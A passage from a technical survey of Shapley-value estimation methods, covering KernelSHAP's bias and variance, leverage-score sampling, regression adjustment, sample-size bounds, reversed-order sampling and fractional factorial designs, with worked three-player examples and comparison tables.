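$$\hat\beta=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\hat A^{-1}\hat b-v(N)}{\mathbf 1^\top\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right),$$

provided that $\hat A$ has an inverse.

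As in Stratified SVARM, each evaluation informs every player's estimate. Benati and colleagues' formula, from the game-theory literature, shows how:

$$\phi_i=\frac{v(N)}{n}+\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\neq N} c_i(S)\,v(S),\qquad c_i(S)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)\binom{n-2}{s-1}}\times\begin{cases}n-s & i\in S\\ -s & i\notin S.\end{cases}$$

A coalition's high worth raises the Shapley values of its members and lowers everyone else's. The coefficients are those of the ordinary Shapley formula, with its terms grouped by coalition instead of by marginal contribution.

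If the game is additive, the regression gives the exact Shapley values once the sample determines every player's amount. This takes $n-1$ suitable coalitions, or about as many evaluations as one random order, which would also give the exact values.

### Bias and variance

The fit multiplies the inverse of $\hat A$ by $\hat b$, and both depend on the same random draws. For this reason, Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, could not establish whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, and proved only that it converges to the Shapley values as the sample grows. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, conclude that it is not unbiased, because for any sample size there is some chance that the sampled coalitions do not determine all the amounts, and then no unique estimate exists.

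In the three-player game, this is the only source of bias. It happens when all the draws come from a single coalition and its complement, which has probability 1/27 with four draws. If the program then splits the remainder equally between the other two players, player 1's estimate averages 3.58 in those cases, and the overall bias is about −0.009, which is negligible next to the sampling error.

Covert and Lee also constructed an unbiased estimator, "unbiased KernelSHAP". It uses the expected value $A$ of $\hat A$, which can be calculated without evaluating $v$, so only $\hat b$ has to come from the sample. The method is equivalent to sampling the terms in Benati and colleagues' formula and dividing each by its probability. Its variance is easy to calculate and shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

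The unbiased version is usually much less accurate than the original. Covert and Lee estimated Shapley values for 100 predictions on each of four data sets and counted the samples each method needed to reach the same mean squared error. The unbiased version needed about 24 times as many as the original on bank-marketing data, 30 times on census data, 36 times on cancer data and over 1,200 times on German credit data. In a separate test on one census prediction, repeated 250 times, nearly all of the original's error came from variance rather than bias.

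The three-player game shows where the extra variance comes from. The table gives the sum of the variances of the three players' estimates, multiplied by the number of evaluations. The figures hold for large samples.

| Estimator | Total variance × evaluations |
|---|---|
| Random orders | 26.3 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 99.5 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP after subtracting equal shares | 26.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 25.7 |

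The unbiased version does worst on player 2, whose contributions hardly vary from one ordering of the players to another. This version adds up large positive and negative multiples of whole coalition worths, which cancel only on average. KernelSHAP's regression fits most of each worth, so only the residual adds noise.

The third row uses an adjustment studied in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025). Before sampling, it subtracts $v(N)/n$, here 10/3, from a coalition's worth for each member, and at the end it adds the same amount back to every estimate. The estimator remains unbiased, and in this game the adjustment removes nearly all of the excess variance. In the paper's tests, the adjustment also improved accuracy, though the regression fit was still better overall.

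### Knowing when to stop

Covert and Lee observed in experiments that KernelSHAP's variance also falls in proportion to $1/T$. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved that its estimates are approximately normal for large samples, with a variance of this form. They checked the formula on a four-player game with 256 to 65,536 draws, and it matched the observed spread even at 256. This is a mild test because the game has only 14 coalitions to sample, so 256 draws cover each about 18 times on average, whereas real applications sample a tiny fraction of the coalitions.

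To estimate the variance in practice, Covert and Lee compute several independent KernelSHAP estimates from small batches of draws and scale their spread down to the full sample size. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below a fraction $t$, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. Since the error shrinks at a known rate, an early estimate also gives a forecast of the sample size:

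$$T\approx\frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\text{largest standard deviation per draw}}{\text{highest estimate}-\text{lowest estimate}}\right)^2.$$

In the three-player game, the largest variance per draw is 10.6 and the gap is 1, so $t=0.1$ requires about 1,060 draws and $t=0.01$ about 106,000. The rule is strict here because the players' values are close together. In Covert and Lee's tests, early forecasts tended to be too high and improved with more sampling.

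### Leverage scores

KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights in the sum, but the leverage score, a standard statistical tool, is a better measure of how much a coalition matters to the fit. For a row $x$ of a regression matrix $X$, the score is $x(X^\top X)^{+}x^\top$, where the plus sign means a generalised inverse. It equals the largest share of the total squared prediction that the row can account for under any choice of coefficients. A row with high leverage contains information that the other rows lack, so a sample should rarely miss it.

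Computing leverage scores normally means going through the whole matrix, which here has $2^n-2$ rows. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found a formula that avoids this. The constraint on the total removes the equal-shares part of each row, leaving $1-s/n$ for members and $-s/n$ for the rest. The squares of these entries add up to $s(n-s)/n$. The matrix $X^\top X$ is a multiple of the identity on what remains, so the leverage score is proportional to $w(s)\,s(n-s)$, and the factor $s(n-s)$ cancels. The result is

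$$\ell_S=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

All coalitions of the same size have the same leverage score, and the scores for each size sum to 1. Sampling by leverage therefore means picking a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. Benati and colleagues had already used this rule with their formula in 2018, without connecting it to leverage.

KernelSHAP picks size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, which favours very small and very large coalitions. Chen and colleagues also study the geometric mean of the two rules. With 100 players, the rules compare as follows:

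| Sampling rule | Probability of size $s$ proportional to | Sizes 1 and 99 | Sizes 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | $1/(s(n-s))$ | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| Geometric mean | $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$ | 7.1% | 14.9% |
| Leverage | constant | 2.0% | 21.2% |

### The guarantee for leverage sampling

Musco and Witter call their method Leverage SHAP. It also draws each coalition together with its complement and never draws the same pair twice. They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted amounts have a weighted squared error, over all coalitions, of at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum, if the expected number of evaluations is of the order of

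$$n\log\frac n\delta+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}.$$

The first term is the cost of making the sampled equations resemble the full set, and the second is the cost of accuracy.

A good fit would be of little use if quite different amounts could fit almost equally well. Here they can't, because moving the amounts away from the Shapley values raises the error at the same rate in every direction that keeps the total fixed. The guarantee therefore becomes a bound on the estimates themselves:

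$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2.$$

The number $\gamma$ compares the part of the game that the best additive function misses with the part it explains beyond equal shares. It is zero for an additive game whose players have different values. In the three-player game it is 25.7, because the players' values are nearly equal and the additive fit explains little of the difference between coalitions. The proof gives a tighter bound, with the sum of $(\phi_i-v(N)/n)^2$ in place of the sum of $\phi_i^2$. In this game the first sum is 0.5 and the second is 33.8.

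The theorem leaves its constants unspecified and $\gamma$ is unknown in advance, so a user cannot compute a sample size from it. A large-sample approximation is more informative. If the coalitions are drawn independently by leverage, the expected total squared error is about

$$\frac{nR}{T},$$

where $R$ is the minimum of the weighted sum in the theorem of 1988. In the three-player game, $R=8.56$ and $nR=25.7$, as in the table of variances.

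KernelSHAP's sampling rule can be more accurate than leverage sampling, depending on which coalition sizes the regression fits poorly. With 100 players, a given weighted misfit at coalitions of size 1 or 99 contributes about a tenth as much to the error under KernelSHAP's rule as under leverage sampling, but a misfit at size 50 contributes 2.6 times as much. Chen and colleagues give the first guarantees for KernelSHAP. In the worst case, KernelSHAP's bound is larger than leverage sampling's by a factor of the order of $\log n$, but in favourable games it is much smaller. On their data sets, leverage sampling was slightly more accurate than the geometric mean and beat KernelSHAP's rule by a wider margin.

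Musco and Witter compared Leverage SHAP with the KernelSHAP program in the SHAP library, which also uses complements and avoids repeats. On eight data sets with $10n$ evaluations, Leverage SHAP had about half the library's error on average. Errors were largest on a data set about crime in US communities, where the mean squared error relative to the true values was 0.014 for Leverage SHAP, 0.023 for the library and 0.118 for KernelSHAP without the refinements. The error of all three rose with $\gamma$. The Leverage SHAP program they tested fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, a small improvement that their proof does not cover.

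### Fitting a model and correcting it

Nothing confines the fitted function to additive ones. For any function $f$, additivity gives

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f).$$

If a function $f$ has Shapley values that are easy to compute, only those of the residual $v-f$ need sampling. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit $f$ to some sampled coalitions, compute its Shapley values exactly, and estimate those of the residual with a formula like that of unbiased KernelSHAP. The variance then depends on $(v(S)-f(S))^2$ instead of $v(S)^2$. If $f$ fits $v$ poorly, the estimate is noisy but still correct on average.

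The coalitions used to correct $f$ must differ from those used to train it, as the three-player game shows. The fit to {1}, {2,3}, {2} and {1,3} was (3.5, 3, 3.5). It overestimates both {1} and {2,3} by 2.5 and predicts the other two exactly. The two errors cancel in each player's correction, so every correction is zero. Witter and colleagues prove that the correction is always zero when an additive fit is corrected on its own sample, and the result is then the Leverage SHAP estimate.

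The coalitions {3} and {1,2} are still unused. Suppose we evaluate one of them, chosen at random, and count its residual twice to stand for both. Player 3's estimate then becomes 1.17 or 4.5. These average to the true value of 2.83, but each is further from it than the uncorrected 3.5. Removing the bias from a fit can therefore add enough variance to make the estimate less accurate.

To use every evaluation for both training and correction, Witter and colleagues split the sample into $k$ parts, usually ten. For each part, they train a function on the other parts and correct it on that one, then average the $k$ results. They prove that the estimates are unbiased and that, with $k^2n/(\varepsilon\delta)$ evaluations, the total squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest weighted squared residual among the $k$ functions. The bound is loose because the factor $k^2$ is 100 when $k=10$.

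The splitting made little difference to accuracy for additive functions. The gains came from decision trees, which can represent interactions. With $40n$ evaluations on eight data sets, the mean squared error relative to the true values was $1.35\times10^{-4}$ for corrected trees and $4.57\times10^{-4}$ for Leverage SHAP. With few evaluations, the trees were less accurate than KernelSHAP because they had too little data. The test partly favoured the trees, because the games with 30 or more players were predictions of random forests, which are averages of trees.

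*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that most estimators based on sampled coalitions work this way, even if they don't fit a function explicitly. To a first approximation, each estimator's error depends only on the probabilities with which it draws coalitions and the function $f$ that it implicitly subtracts. This function is zero for unbiased KernelSHAP and additive for KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP. For estimators that keep separate averages by coalition size, such as Stratified SVARM, $f$ takes size into account. The approximation holds once the number of evaluations exceeds $n$ by a factor that grows like a power of $\log n$. Liu and colleagues use it to design an estimator that chooses both the probabilities and $f$ from a pilot sample.

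### Guarantees that hold for every game

The bounds for regression depend on how well an additive function fits, which the user does not know. Another line of work assumes only that worths lie within fixed limits and asks how many evaluations are enough for any such game. An estimate is an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-approximation if

$$P\left(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2}\ge\varepsilon\right)\le\delta.$$

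The error here is that of all the players together, so a given $\varepsilon$ becomes a stricter requirement per player as $n$ grows.

Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, compare estimators by this standard. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the best earlier bound for the Shapley value grew like $n(\log n)^2$, and theirs grows like $n\log n$. They argue that a fast estimator should update every player from each evaluation and should not multiply any worth by a factor that grows with $n$. Unbiased KernelSHAP meets only the first condition. Like Stratified SVARM, their estimator keeps an average for each player and each coalition size. It draws size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$.

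Two later results removed the logarithm of $n$. Chen and colleagues showed that unbiased KernelSHAP with the same probabilities needs of the order of $n/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ evaluations. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, improved the dependence on $\delta$ with an inequality that bounds the error of all players at once, instead of using a union bound over them. If every worth lies between $-C$ and $C$, then

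$$T=\frac{4nD^*C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac2\delta,\qquad D^*=\left(\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(n-s)}}\right)^2$$

evaluations are enough, apart from the empty and full coalitions. $D^*$ never exceeds $\pi^2$, so the bound is proportional to $n$. They also prove that no other size probabilities give a smaller value of this bound. The estimator stores only a few numbers per player, while the one by Li and Yu stores $n$ or more for each.

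For 100 players with worths between 0 and 1, $C$ can be set to 1/2, because subtracting 1/2 from every worth leaves the Shapley values unchanged. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound by Li and colleagues requires about 300,000 evaluations, and the version of Li and Yu's bound that fixes the sample sizes in advance requires about a million. If the players share a total of 1 equally, each has a Shapley value of 0.01, and estimating zero for everyone would also give an error of 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take a hundred times as many evaluations.

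Simple random orders do just as well by this standard if no player ever lowers a coalition's worth. The players' variances for each order then add up to at most 1, and Chebyshev's inequality gives $n/(\delta\varepsilon^2)=200{,}000$ evaluations. The newer bounds are much better only when players can also lower the worth, because the variances for one order can then add up to about $n$.

### When does regression beat random orders?

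For large samples and many players, the total squared error is about $n\sum_i\sigma_i^2/T$ for random orders and about $nR/T$ for regression with independent leverage draws, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of player $i$'s marginal contribution. Regression is therefore more accurate when $R$ is smaller than $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$.

The variances depend on how unevenly a coalition's worth changes when one player joins, while $R$ depends on how far the worths are from an additive function. The table gives the total squared error times the number of evaluations for four games with 100 players.

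| Game | Random orders | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Any additive game, plus 1 for coalitions of odd size | 9,900 | 580 |
| Majority vote | 98 | 38 |
| One runway that every aircraft needs, at a cost of 1 | 98 | 415 |
| Worth equal to $(s/n)^2$ | 0.33 | 16.5 |

The first game is nearly additive if the players' amounts are large compared with 1. The bonus appears or disappears each time a player joins, so each marginal contribution is off by 1 in one direction or the other, while each coalition's worth is off by at most 1. Regression is 17 times as accurate for the same number of evaluations. It typically has the advantage when worths closely follow an additive pattern, with small, irregular departures.

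The last game is also fairly close to additive, since no worth differs by more than 1/4 from the equal-shares prediction $s/n$. Random orders are still 50 times as accurate, because the worth changes smoothly and each arrival adds nearly the same amount as the one before. The runway game is worse for regression in another way, because any single aircraft needs the whole runway and no additive function can represent a worth that jumps to its maximum with the first player.

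These figures are for coalitions drawn one at a time. Drawing each coalition with its complement can reduce the regression's error substantially. Subtracting a function of coalition size alone from the game can also help. If that function is zero for the empty and full coalitions, it gives every player a Shapley value of zero, so subtracting it leaves the Shapley values unchanged. In the last three games, the right function removes the whole misfit.

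A pilot sample of player orders can show which method suits a given game. Each order passes through one coalition of every size from 1 to $n-1$, and each of these is a random coalition of its size, as in leverage sampling. The same evaluations therefore give estimates of the players' variances and, after a regression on the coalitions, of $R$. The pilot must include several orders, because a single order has $n-1$ intermediate coalitions and the regression has $n-1$ free parameters, so it would fit the coalitions' values exactly in any game.

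## Does it help to balance the coalitions that are evaluated?

Latin squares and orthogonal arrays balance the positions that players hold in the sampled orders. An estimator can also balance the coalitions themselves. It can evaluate each coalition together with its complement (the players left out), or use a set of coalitions chosen in advance so that certain errors cancel. Both methods rely on a formula that separates the parts of a value function that affect the Shapley value from those that don't.

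### Which parts of a game matter

Let $x_j=1$ if player $j$ belongs to a coalition and $x_j=-1$ if not. Every value function is then a sum of products of these numbers:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}\beta_T\prod_{j\in T}x_j .$$

The coefficient $\beta_T$ is the average, over all $2^n$ coalitions, of $v(S)$ times the product for $T$. In the three-player game, the constant is 3.75, the single-player coefficients are $\beta_1=2$, $\beta_2=1.75$ and $\beta_3=1.5$, and the only other nonzero coefficients are $\beta_{13}=1.25$ and $\beta_{123}=-0.25$.

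Each term is a small game whose Shapley values follow from the axioms. Players outside $T$ are dummies, and the members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they share equally whatever the term adds between the empty coalition and the full group. The product is 1 for the full group and $(-1)^{|T|}$ for the empty coalition. The difference is 2 if $T$ has an odd number of members and 0 if it has an even number. Summing over the terms gives

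$$\phi_i=2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\text{ odd}}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

For player 1 this is $2(2-0.25/3)=23/6$. Players 2 and 3 get $2(1.75-0.25/3)=20/6$ and $2(1.5-0.25/3)=17/6$, as before. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) has a minus sign in the same formula because it codes presence as −1.

The leading part, $2\beta_i$, is the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contribution over all coalitions of the other players with equal weight. In the three-player game, the Banzhaf values are 4, 3.5 and 3, which add up to 10.5 instead of 10.

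Even-order terms affect the worth of coalitions but not any player's Shapley value, so they are pure noise for an estimator. They can also be very large. Suppose the players are towns and a coalition's worth is the number of roads between its members and the other towns. A coalition and its complement then have the same worth, so only even-order terms appear and every Shapley value is zero.

Replacing a coalition by its complement reverses the sign of every $x_j$. Products of an even number of them stay the same, and products of an odd number change sign. Half the difference,

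$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\tfrac12\left[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\right],$$

therefore contains only odd-order terms and has the same Shapley values as $v$.

### An order and its reverse

If the players in $S$ come before player $i$ in an order, then everyone else except $i$ comes before $i$ in the reverse order. The average of player $i$'s two contributions is

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S\cup\{i\})-v_{\text{odd}}(S).$$

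Averaging an order with its reverse is thus the same as using one order of the game $v_{\text{odd}}$. It takes no more evaluations than two independent orders, and the estimates are still unbiased and efficient. In simulation, this technique is called antithetic sampling.

This also explains why an order and its reverse together give exact Shapley values for games with only pairwise interactions. Removing the even-order terms leaves an additive game, in which any single order gives the exact values. Mayer and Wüthrich prove this result, which appears without proof in the SHAP library's manual. With 101 players, the two orders take 201 evaluations, while a component orthogonal array has 10,100 orders.

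The three-player game has a small three-way term, so a reversed pair is close but not exact:

| Orders | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1) | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2) | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value | 3.83 | 3.33 | 2.83 |

The players' variances add up to 0.67 for an order paired with its reverse and to 6.58 for two independent orders. But pairing doubles player 2's variance, from 0.11 to 0.22, because reversing an order never changes the amount player 2 adds, so the second order gives no new information.

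In Illés and Kerényi's formula, pairing multiplies the variance by $1+\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between a player's contributions in the two orders. The factor ranges from 0, when every pair gives the exact Shapley value, to 2, when the second order adds no information. For the 2009 test games, the factor can be derived from the rules of each game. The table compares it with the share of variance that remains after balancing positions alone, as a Latin square does to a first approximation.

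| Game and player | Variance left by balancing positions | Variance left by reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric voting, any player | 0 | 0.999 |
| Airport, costliest aircraft | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Spanning tree, any player | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Electoral College, largest state | about 0.64 | about 1.98 |
| Electoral College, state with 3 votes | about 0.98 | about 1.7 |
| Shoes, any player | 0.96 | 0 |

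In the shoe game, a left-shoe owner adds 1 if more right shoes than left shoes came before, and 0 otherwise. Reversing the order swaps these two cases, so the two contributions always add up to 1, and averaging them gives the exact Shapley value of 1/2.

Voting games are at the other extreme. With five equal voters, the third to arrive is also third in the reverse order, so a reversed pair gives this voter 1 and the others 0, whereas the array of 20 orders gives the exact values. The reverse order also adds no information in any other game where the worths of a coalition and its complement always add up to $v(N)$, because the complement's worth is known in advance and each player's contribution is the same in both orders. The Electoral College is nearly such a game, since one side wins unless the vote is tied.

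Balancing positions and reversing orders can also work together. In the spanning tree game with 100 players, averaging an order with its reverse gives an estimate of 51 for the players who come first and last and 1 for everyone else. In a Latin square of 100 orders, each player comes first once and last once. Adding the reverse of each order therefore gives every player the exact Shapley value, $(51+51+98)/100=2$, with fewer than 20,000 evaluations. Independent orders need about 16 million evaluations for a standard error of 10 per cent.

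### Tests of reversed orders

Illés and Kerényi's algorithm learns, for one player at a time, which positions to swap to form the second order, instead of starting from the reverse order. It aims to make the player's contribution in the second order as negatively correlated as possible with the contribution in the first. It measures the effect of swapping each pair of positions in some trial orders, then builds a full set of swaps greedily. Learning uses about $m_1n^2/6$ marginal contributions, where $m_1$ is the number of trial orders.

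They tested the algorithm on the five games of 2009, with 100 voters instead of 1,000 in symmetric voting, and on three others. The correlations after 9,500 trial orders were:

- −0.93 for the spanning tree game, where the learned swaps came close to reversing the order
- −0.83 for the shoe game
- −0.56 for a bankruptcy game
- −0.99 for a game in which a coalition of $s$ players is worth $s^2$
- −1.00 for a game in which it is worth the number of pairs it can form
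- −0.05 for the airport game
- −0.01 for symmetric voting
- +0.14 for the Electoral College

Learning takes a lot of computation. With a budget equal to 4 million simple contributions, learning with 1,000 trial orders reduced the standard error in the spanning tree game by 43 per cent. With a budget of 1.7 million, learning used nearly all of it, and the standard error was more than three times that of simple random sampling. Reversing each order requires no learning and gives a stronger negative correlation in both the spanning tree game (−0.985) and the shoe game (−1).

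In voting games, no way of pairing orders can help much when a player rarely contributes. If a player adds 1 with probability $p\le1/2$ and 0 otherwise, the lowest possible correlation between its contributions in two orders is $-p/(1-p)$, which is close to zero when $p$ is small. For the largest state, Illés and Kerényi also tried groups of three orders, each made from the previous one by moving the last third of the players to the front. This reduced the standard error by about 10 per cent, the most that groups of three can achieve. These shifts are among the cyclic shifts that generate a Latin square.

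*Assessing Antithetic Sampling for Approximating Shapley, Banzhaf, and Owen Values* tested plain reversal on four games of 20 players. Reversed pairs were clearly more accurate than simple random sampling in the airport, bankruptcy and glove games, but in the weighted voting game they converged most slowly of all the methods. The votes in that game total 64 and a coalition needs 32 to win, so a coalition and its complement both win only if each has exactly 32 votes. In almost every pair, the second order therefore gives each player the same marginal contribution as the first.

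Reversal improved the estimates for the airport game here but hardly at all for Illés and Kerényi, because the runway costs differ. In their game, several aircraft needed the costliest runway, so any one of them usually adds nothing to the total cost. In the 20-player game, only one aircraft needs the longest runway, so it adds to the cost in every order, and reversal halves the variance of its estimate.

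According to the study, convexity may explain which games benefit. In a convex game, a player's contribution never falls as the coalition grows. The study classes airport games as convex, but under its own definition they are the opposite, with contributions that never rise. Either property guarantees that reversal does not increase the variance. Suppose each player arrives at an independent random time. If contributions never rise, a player's contribution cannot increase when that player arrives later or another arrives earlier. In the reverse order, the same changes cannot decrease it. A standard inequality for functions of independent variables then rules out a positive correlation between the player's contributions in the two orders.

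Stratification by position reduced the error more than reversal did. On the bankruptcy game, reversed pairs were more accurate than Illés and Kerényi's learned swaps, and all four stratified methods were more accurate than either. The study also combined stratification with reversal. A player with $h$ others ahead has $n-h-1$ ahead in the reverse order, so the combined method samples half of the strata and uses the complements for the other half. This improved the estimates in the airport game, made little difference in the bankruptcy and glove games, and made the estimates worse in the voting game. The comparisons count samples per player, so they ignore the extra evaluations that stratified sampling needs when the user wants every player's value.

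### Complementary coalitions in regression

Regression can use the same idea by sampling coalitions in complementary pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the fit then splits into two separate problems, one for the odd part of the game and one for the even part, and that only the odd part affects the Shapley estimates. Adding all pairwise interactions to a paired additive regression therefore leaves the estimates unchanged, and so does adding all fourth-order terms to a paired regression that already includes orders one to three.

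Paired regression is therefore also exact for games with only pairwise interactions. Mayer and Wüthrich show that $n-1$ suitable coalitions, their complements and the full group are enough, which takes as many evaluations as an order and its reverse. They also suggest comparing the estimates from different choices of coalitions. If the estimates differ, the game must have interactions among three or more players.

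Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, for large samples, pairing never increases the variance of KernelSHAP. Their theorem compares equal numbers of draws, however, and a paired draw takes two evaluations. For equal numbers of evaluations, pairing can double the variance. Let $R$ be the weighted squared misfit of the best additive function, as in the previous section. It splits into $R_{\text{odd}}+R_{\text{even}}$, the misfits of the odd and even parts. With independent leverage draws and $T$ evaluations, the total squared error is about

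$$\frac{n(R_{\text{odd}}+R_{\text{even}})}{T}\ \text{ for single coalitions and }\ \frac{2nR_{\text{odd}}}{T}\ \text{ for pairs.}$$

Pairing removes the even misfit but halves the number of independent draws, so it helps when $R_{\text{even}}$ is larger than $R_{\text{odd}}$. In the three-player game, $R_{\text{even}}=8.33$ and $R_{\text{odd}}=0.22$, so the error falls by a factor of 19. For the four games with 100 players, the total squared error times the number of evaluations is:

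| Game | Random orders | Reversed pairs of orders | Regression | Paired regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any additive game, plus 1 for coalitions of odd size | 9,900 | 0 | 580 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 98 | 97 | 38 | 75 |
| One runway that every aircraft needs, at a cost of 1 | 98 | 97 | 415 | 317 |
| Worth equal to $(s/n)^2$ | 0.33 | 0 | 16.5 | 0 |

The result in the first row holds only when the number of players is even. With 100 players, a coalition and its complement either both get the bonus or both miss it, so the bonus cancels. With 99 players, exactly one of them gets it, so the bonus is entirely in the odd part, and pairing doubles the variance of the random-order estimate.

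Fitting an additive function to a pilot sample of pairs shows whether pairing helps. It does if the residuals of each coalition and its complement mostly have the same sign, because the errors then come mainly from the even part.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared paired and unpaired sampling with 10,000 evaluations, using a regression that also includes selected interactions. Paired sampling was more accurate on every data set they show, but they warn that it can be less accurate because it halves the number of independent observations.

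Paired orders and paired regression differ when a game consists of separate games played by separate groups. In any single order, the contributions of a group's members add up to exactly what the group earns, because other groups' arrivals do not affect its earnings. Mayer and Wüthrich show that regression lacks this property. In their five-player example, players 1 and 2 interact only with each other, and the other three play a more complicated game. One order and its reverse gave the exact values of players 1 and 2. Paired regression with 100 draws estimated player 1's value as −0.859 instead of the exact −0.815, because the error in fitting the other group's game affects every player's estimate.

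Regression can be the better choice when evaluations take a lot of compute. In a ten-player game, Mayer and Wüthrich found that paired orders had smaller errors than paired regression for the same number of draws. But a paired draw takes two evaluations for regression and about $2n$ for orders. After they adjusted for the number of evaluations, regression was more accurate.

### Choosing a fraction of the coalitions

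Pairing balances each coalition against one other. Experimental designers have long used larger balanced sets, called fractional factorial designs. A full factorial design tries every combination of factors, with each factor at one of two levels, such as a high or a low temperature. A coalition is one such combination, with each player either present or absent. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) pointed out the resemblance, and Zhou, Mee and colleagues (2025) built an estimator from these designs in *Fast approximation of Shapley values through fractional factorial designs*.

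The coalitions {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3} are a half fraction of the three-player game, since they are four of its eight coalitions. They are the ones for which $x_1x_2x_3=1$, an equation that designers call the defining relation. To estimate $\beta_2$, we add the worths of the coalitions that contain player 2, subtract the others and divide by 4:

$$\tfrac14(-1+3-0+10)=3 .$$

The true value of $\beta_2$ is 1.75, but the estimate is $\beta_2+\beta_{13}=1.75+1.25=3$. In these four coalitions, $x_2$ always equals $x_1x_3$, so no calculation can separate player 2's effect from the interaction between players 1 and 3. This mixing is called aliasing, which the statistician C. F. Jeff Wu describes as the drawback of running fewer experiments. The estimates for players 1 and 3 are unaffected because the interactions mixed with their effects are zero. Doubling the three estimates gives 4, 6 and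 3, which wrongly ranks player 2 first and adds up to 13 instead of 10.

The other half of the coalitions (the empty one and the three pairs) gives an estimate of 0.5 for $\beta_2$, which equals $\beta_2-\beta_{13}$. Averaging the two halves gives the correct 1.75. Adding the complement of every coalition in a design is called a foldover. It separates odd-order terms from even-order ones, as pairing does. With three players, the foldover of a half fraction is the full set of coalitions, but with more players a foldover design can still be a small part of the whole.

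Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, describes a design in which the complement of every run is also a run. The experiment tested how acid concentration, catalyst concentration, temperature and monomer concentration affect a product's stability, using eight runs instead of 16. The design used all eight combinations of the first three factors and set the fourth to the product of their signs, which gives the defining relation $x_1x_2x_3x_4=1$. Single effects are not mixed with pairwise interactions, but each is mixed with the interaction of the other three factors.

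For four players, this design consists of the empty coalition, the six pairs and the full group. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it contains players 1, 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Of these eight coalitions, only the full group is worth 1, so the design gives every player an estimate of 1/4. The true values are 1/3 for players 1, 2 and 3, and 0 for player 4, who contributes nothing to any coalition.

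The resolution of a design is the number of players in the shortest product that its defining relations hold constant. The half fraction of the three-player game has resolution III, so it mixes single-player effects with pairwise interactions. Rocke's example has resolution IV and mixes single-player effects with three-way interactions. Designs with higher resolution need more coalitions.

### Exact values from about $n^2$ coalitions

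If terms of order five and higher are zero, the formula for a player's Shapley value needs only the player's $\beta_i$ and the sum of the three-way coefficients that include the player. The individual interactions do not have to be estimated separately. For 100 players, this means estimating 200 numbers instead of the coefficients of all 161,700 three-way interactions.

About $n^2$ evaluations are enough to find these numbers. For example, we can evaluate every single player, every pair, their complements and the full group, which takes $n^2+n+1$ evaluations for five or more players. Under the same assumption,

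$$\phi_i=v_{\text{odd}}(\{i\})-v_{\text{odd}}(\emptyset)-\frac16\sum_{j\ne i}\left[v_{\text{odd}}(\{i\})+v_{\text{odd}}(\{j\})-v_{\text{odd}}(\{i,j\})-v_{\text{odd}}(\emptyset)\right].$$

For player 1 in the three-player game, the first two terms give $-1.5+5=3.5$ and each bracket is −1, so the result is $3.5+2/6=23/6$. This simple design uses only very small and very large coalitions, so in a majority vote among 101 players it would give everyone a value of zero.

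Zhou and colleagues recursively build a more balanced set of fewer than $4n^2-4$ coalitions. They state that this set gives the exact Shapley values under certain conditions, and that otherwise adding a number of coalitions proportional to $n^2$ gives accurate estimates. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, the basic version treats all interactions of order five and above as zero, and the extra coalitions correct the resulting bias. The basic design uses fewer than 3,596 coalitions with 30 players and fewer than 40,800 with 101 players.

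Ignoring the higher-order terms can cause large errors, even if the coefficients of the lower-order terms are known exactly. In a majority vote among five players, the terms of orders one and three give each player a Shapley value of 0.125 instead of 0.2. With 101 players, they give −1.25 instead of 0.0099.

Zhou and colleagues report that their method was much more accurate than several popular ones with the same amount of computation. Fumagalli and colleagues found that the advantage depends on the game. They tested the design on predictions of machine-learning models, treating the models' inputs as players. The table shows mean squared errors with about 100 evaluations per player. The first two models are ensembles of decision trees, and the last two are neural networks.

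| Game | Players | Fractional factorial design | Leverage SHAP | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 15 | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | $3.4\times10^{-4}$ | $5.3\times10^{-3}$ |
| Breast cancer | 30 | $6.4\times10^{-7}$ | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $1.1\times10^{-4}$ |
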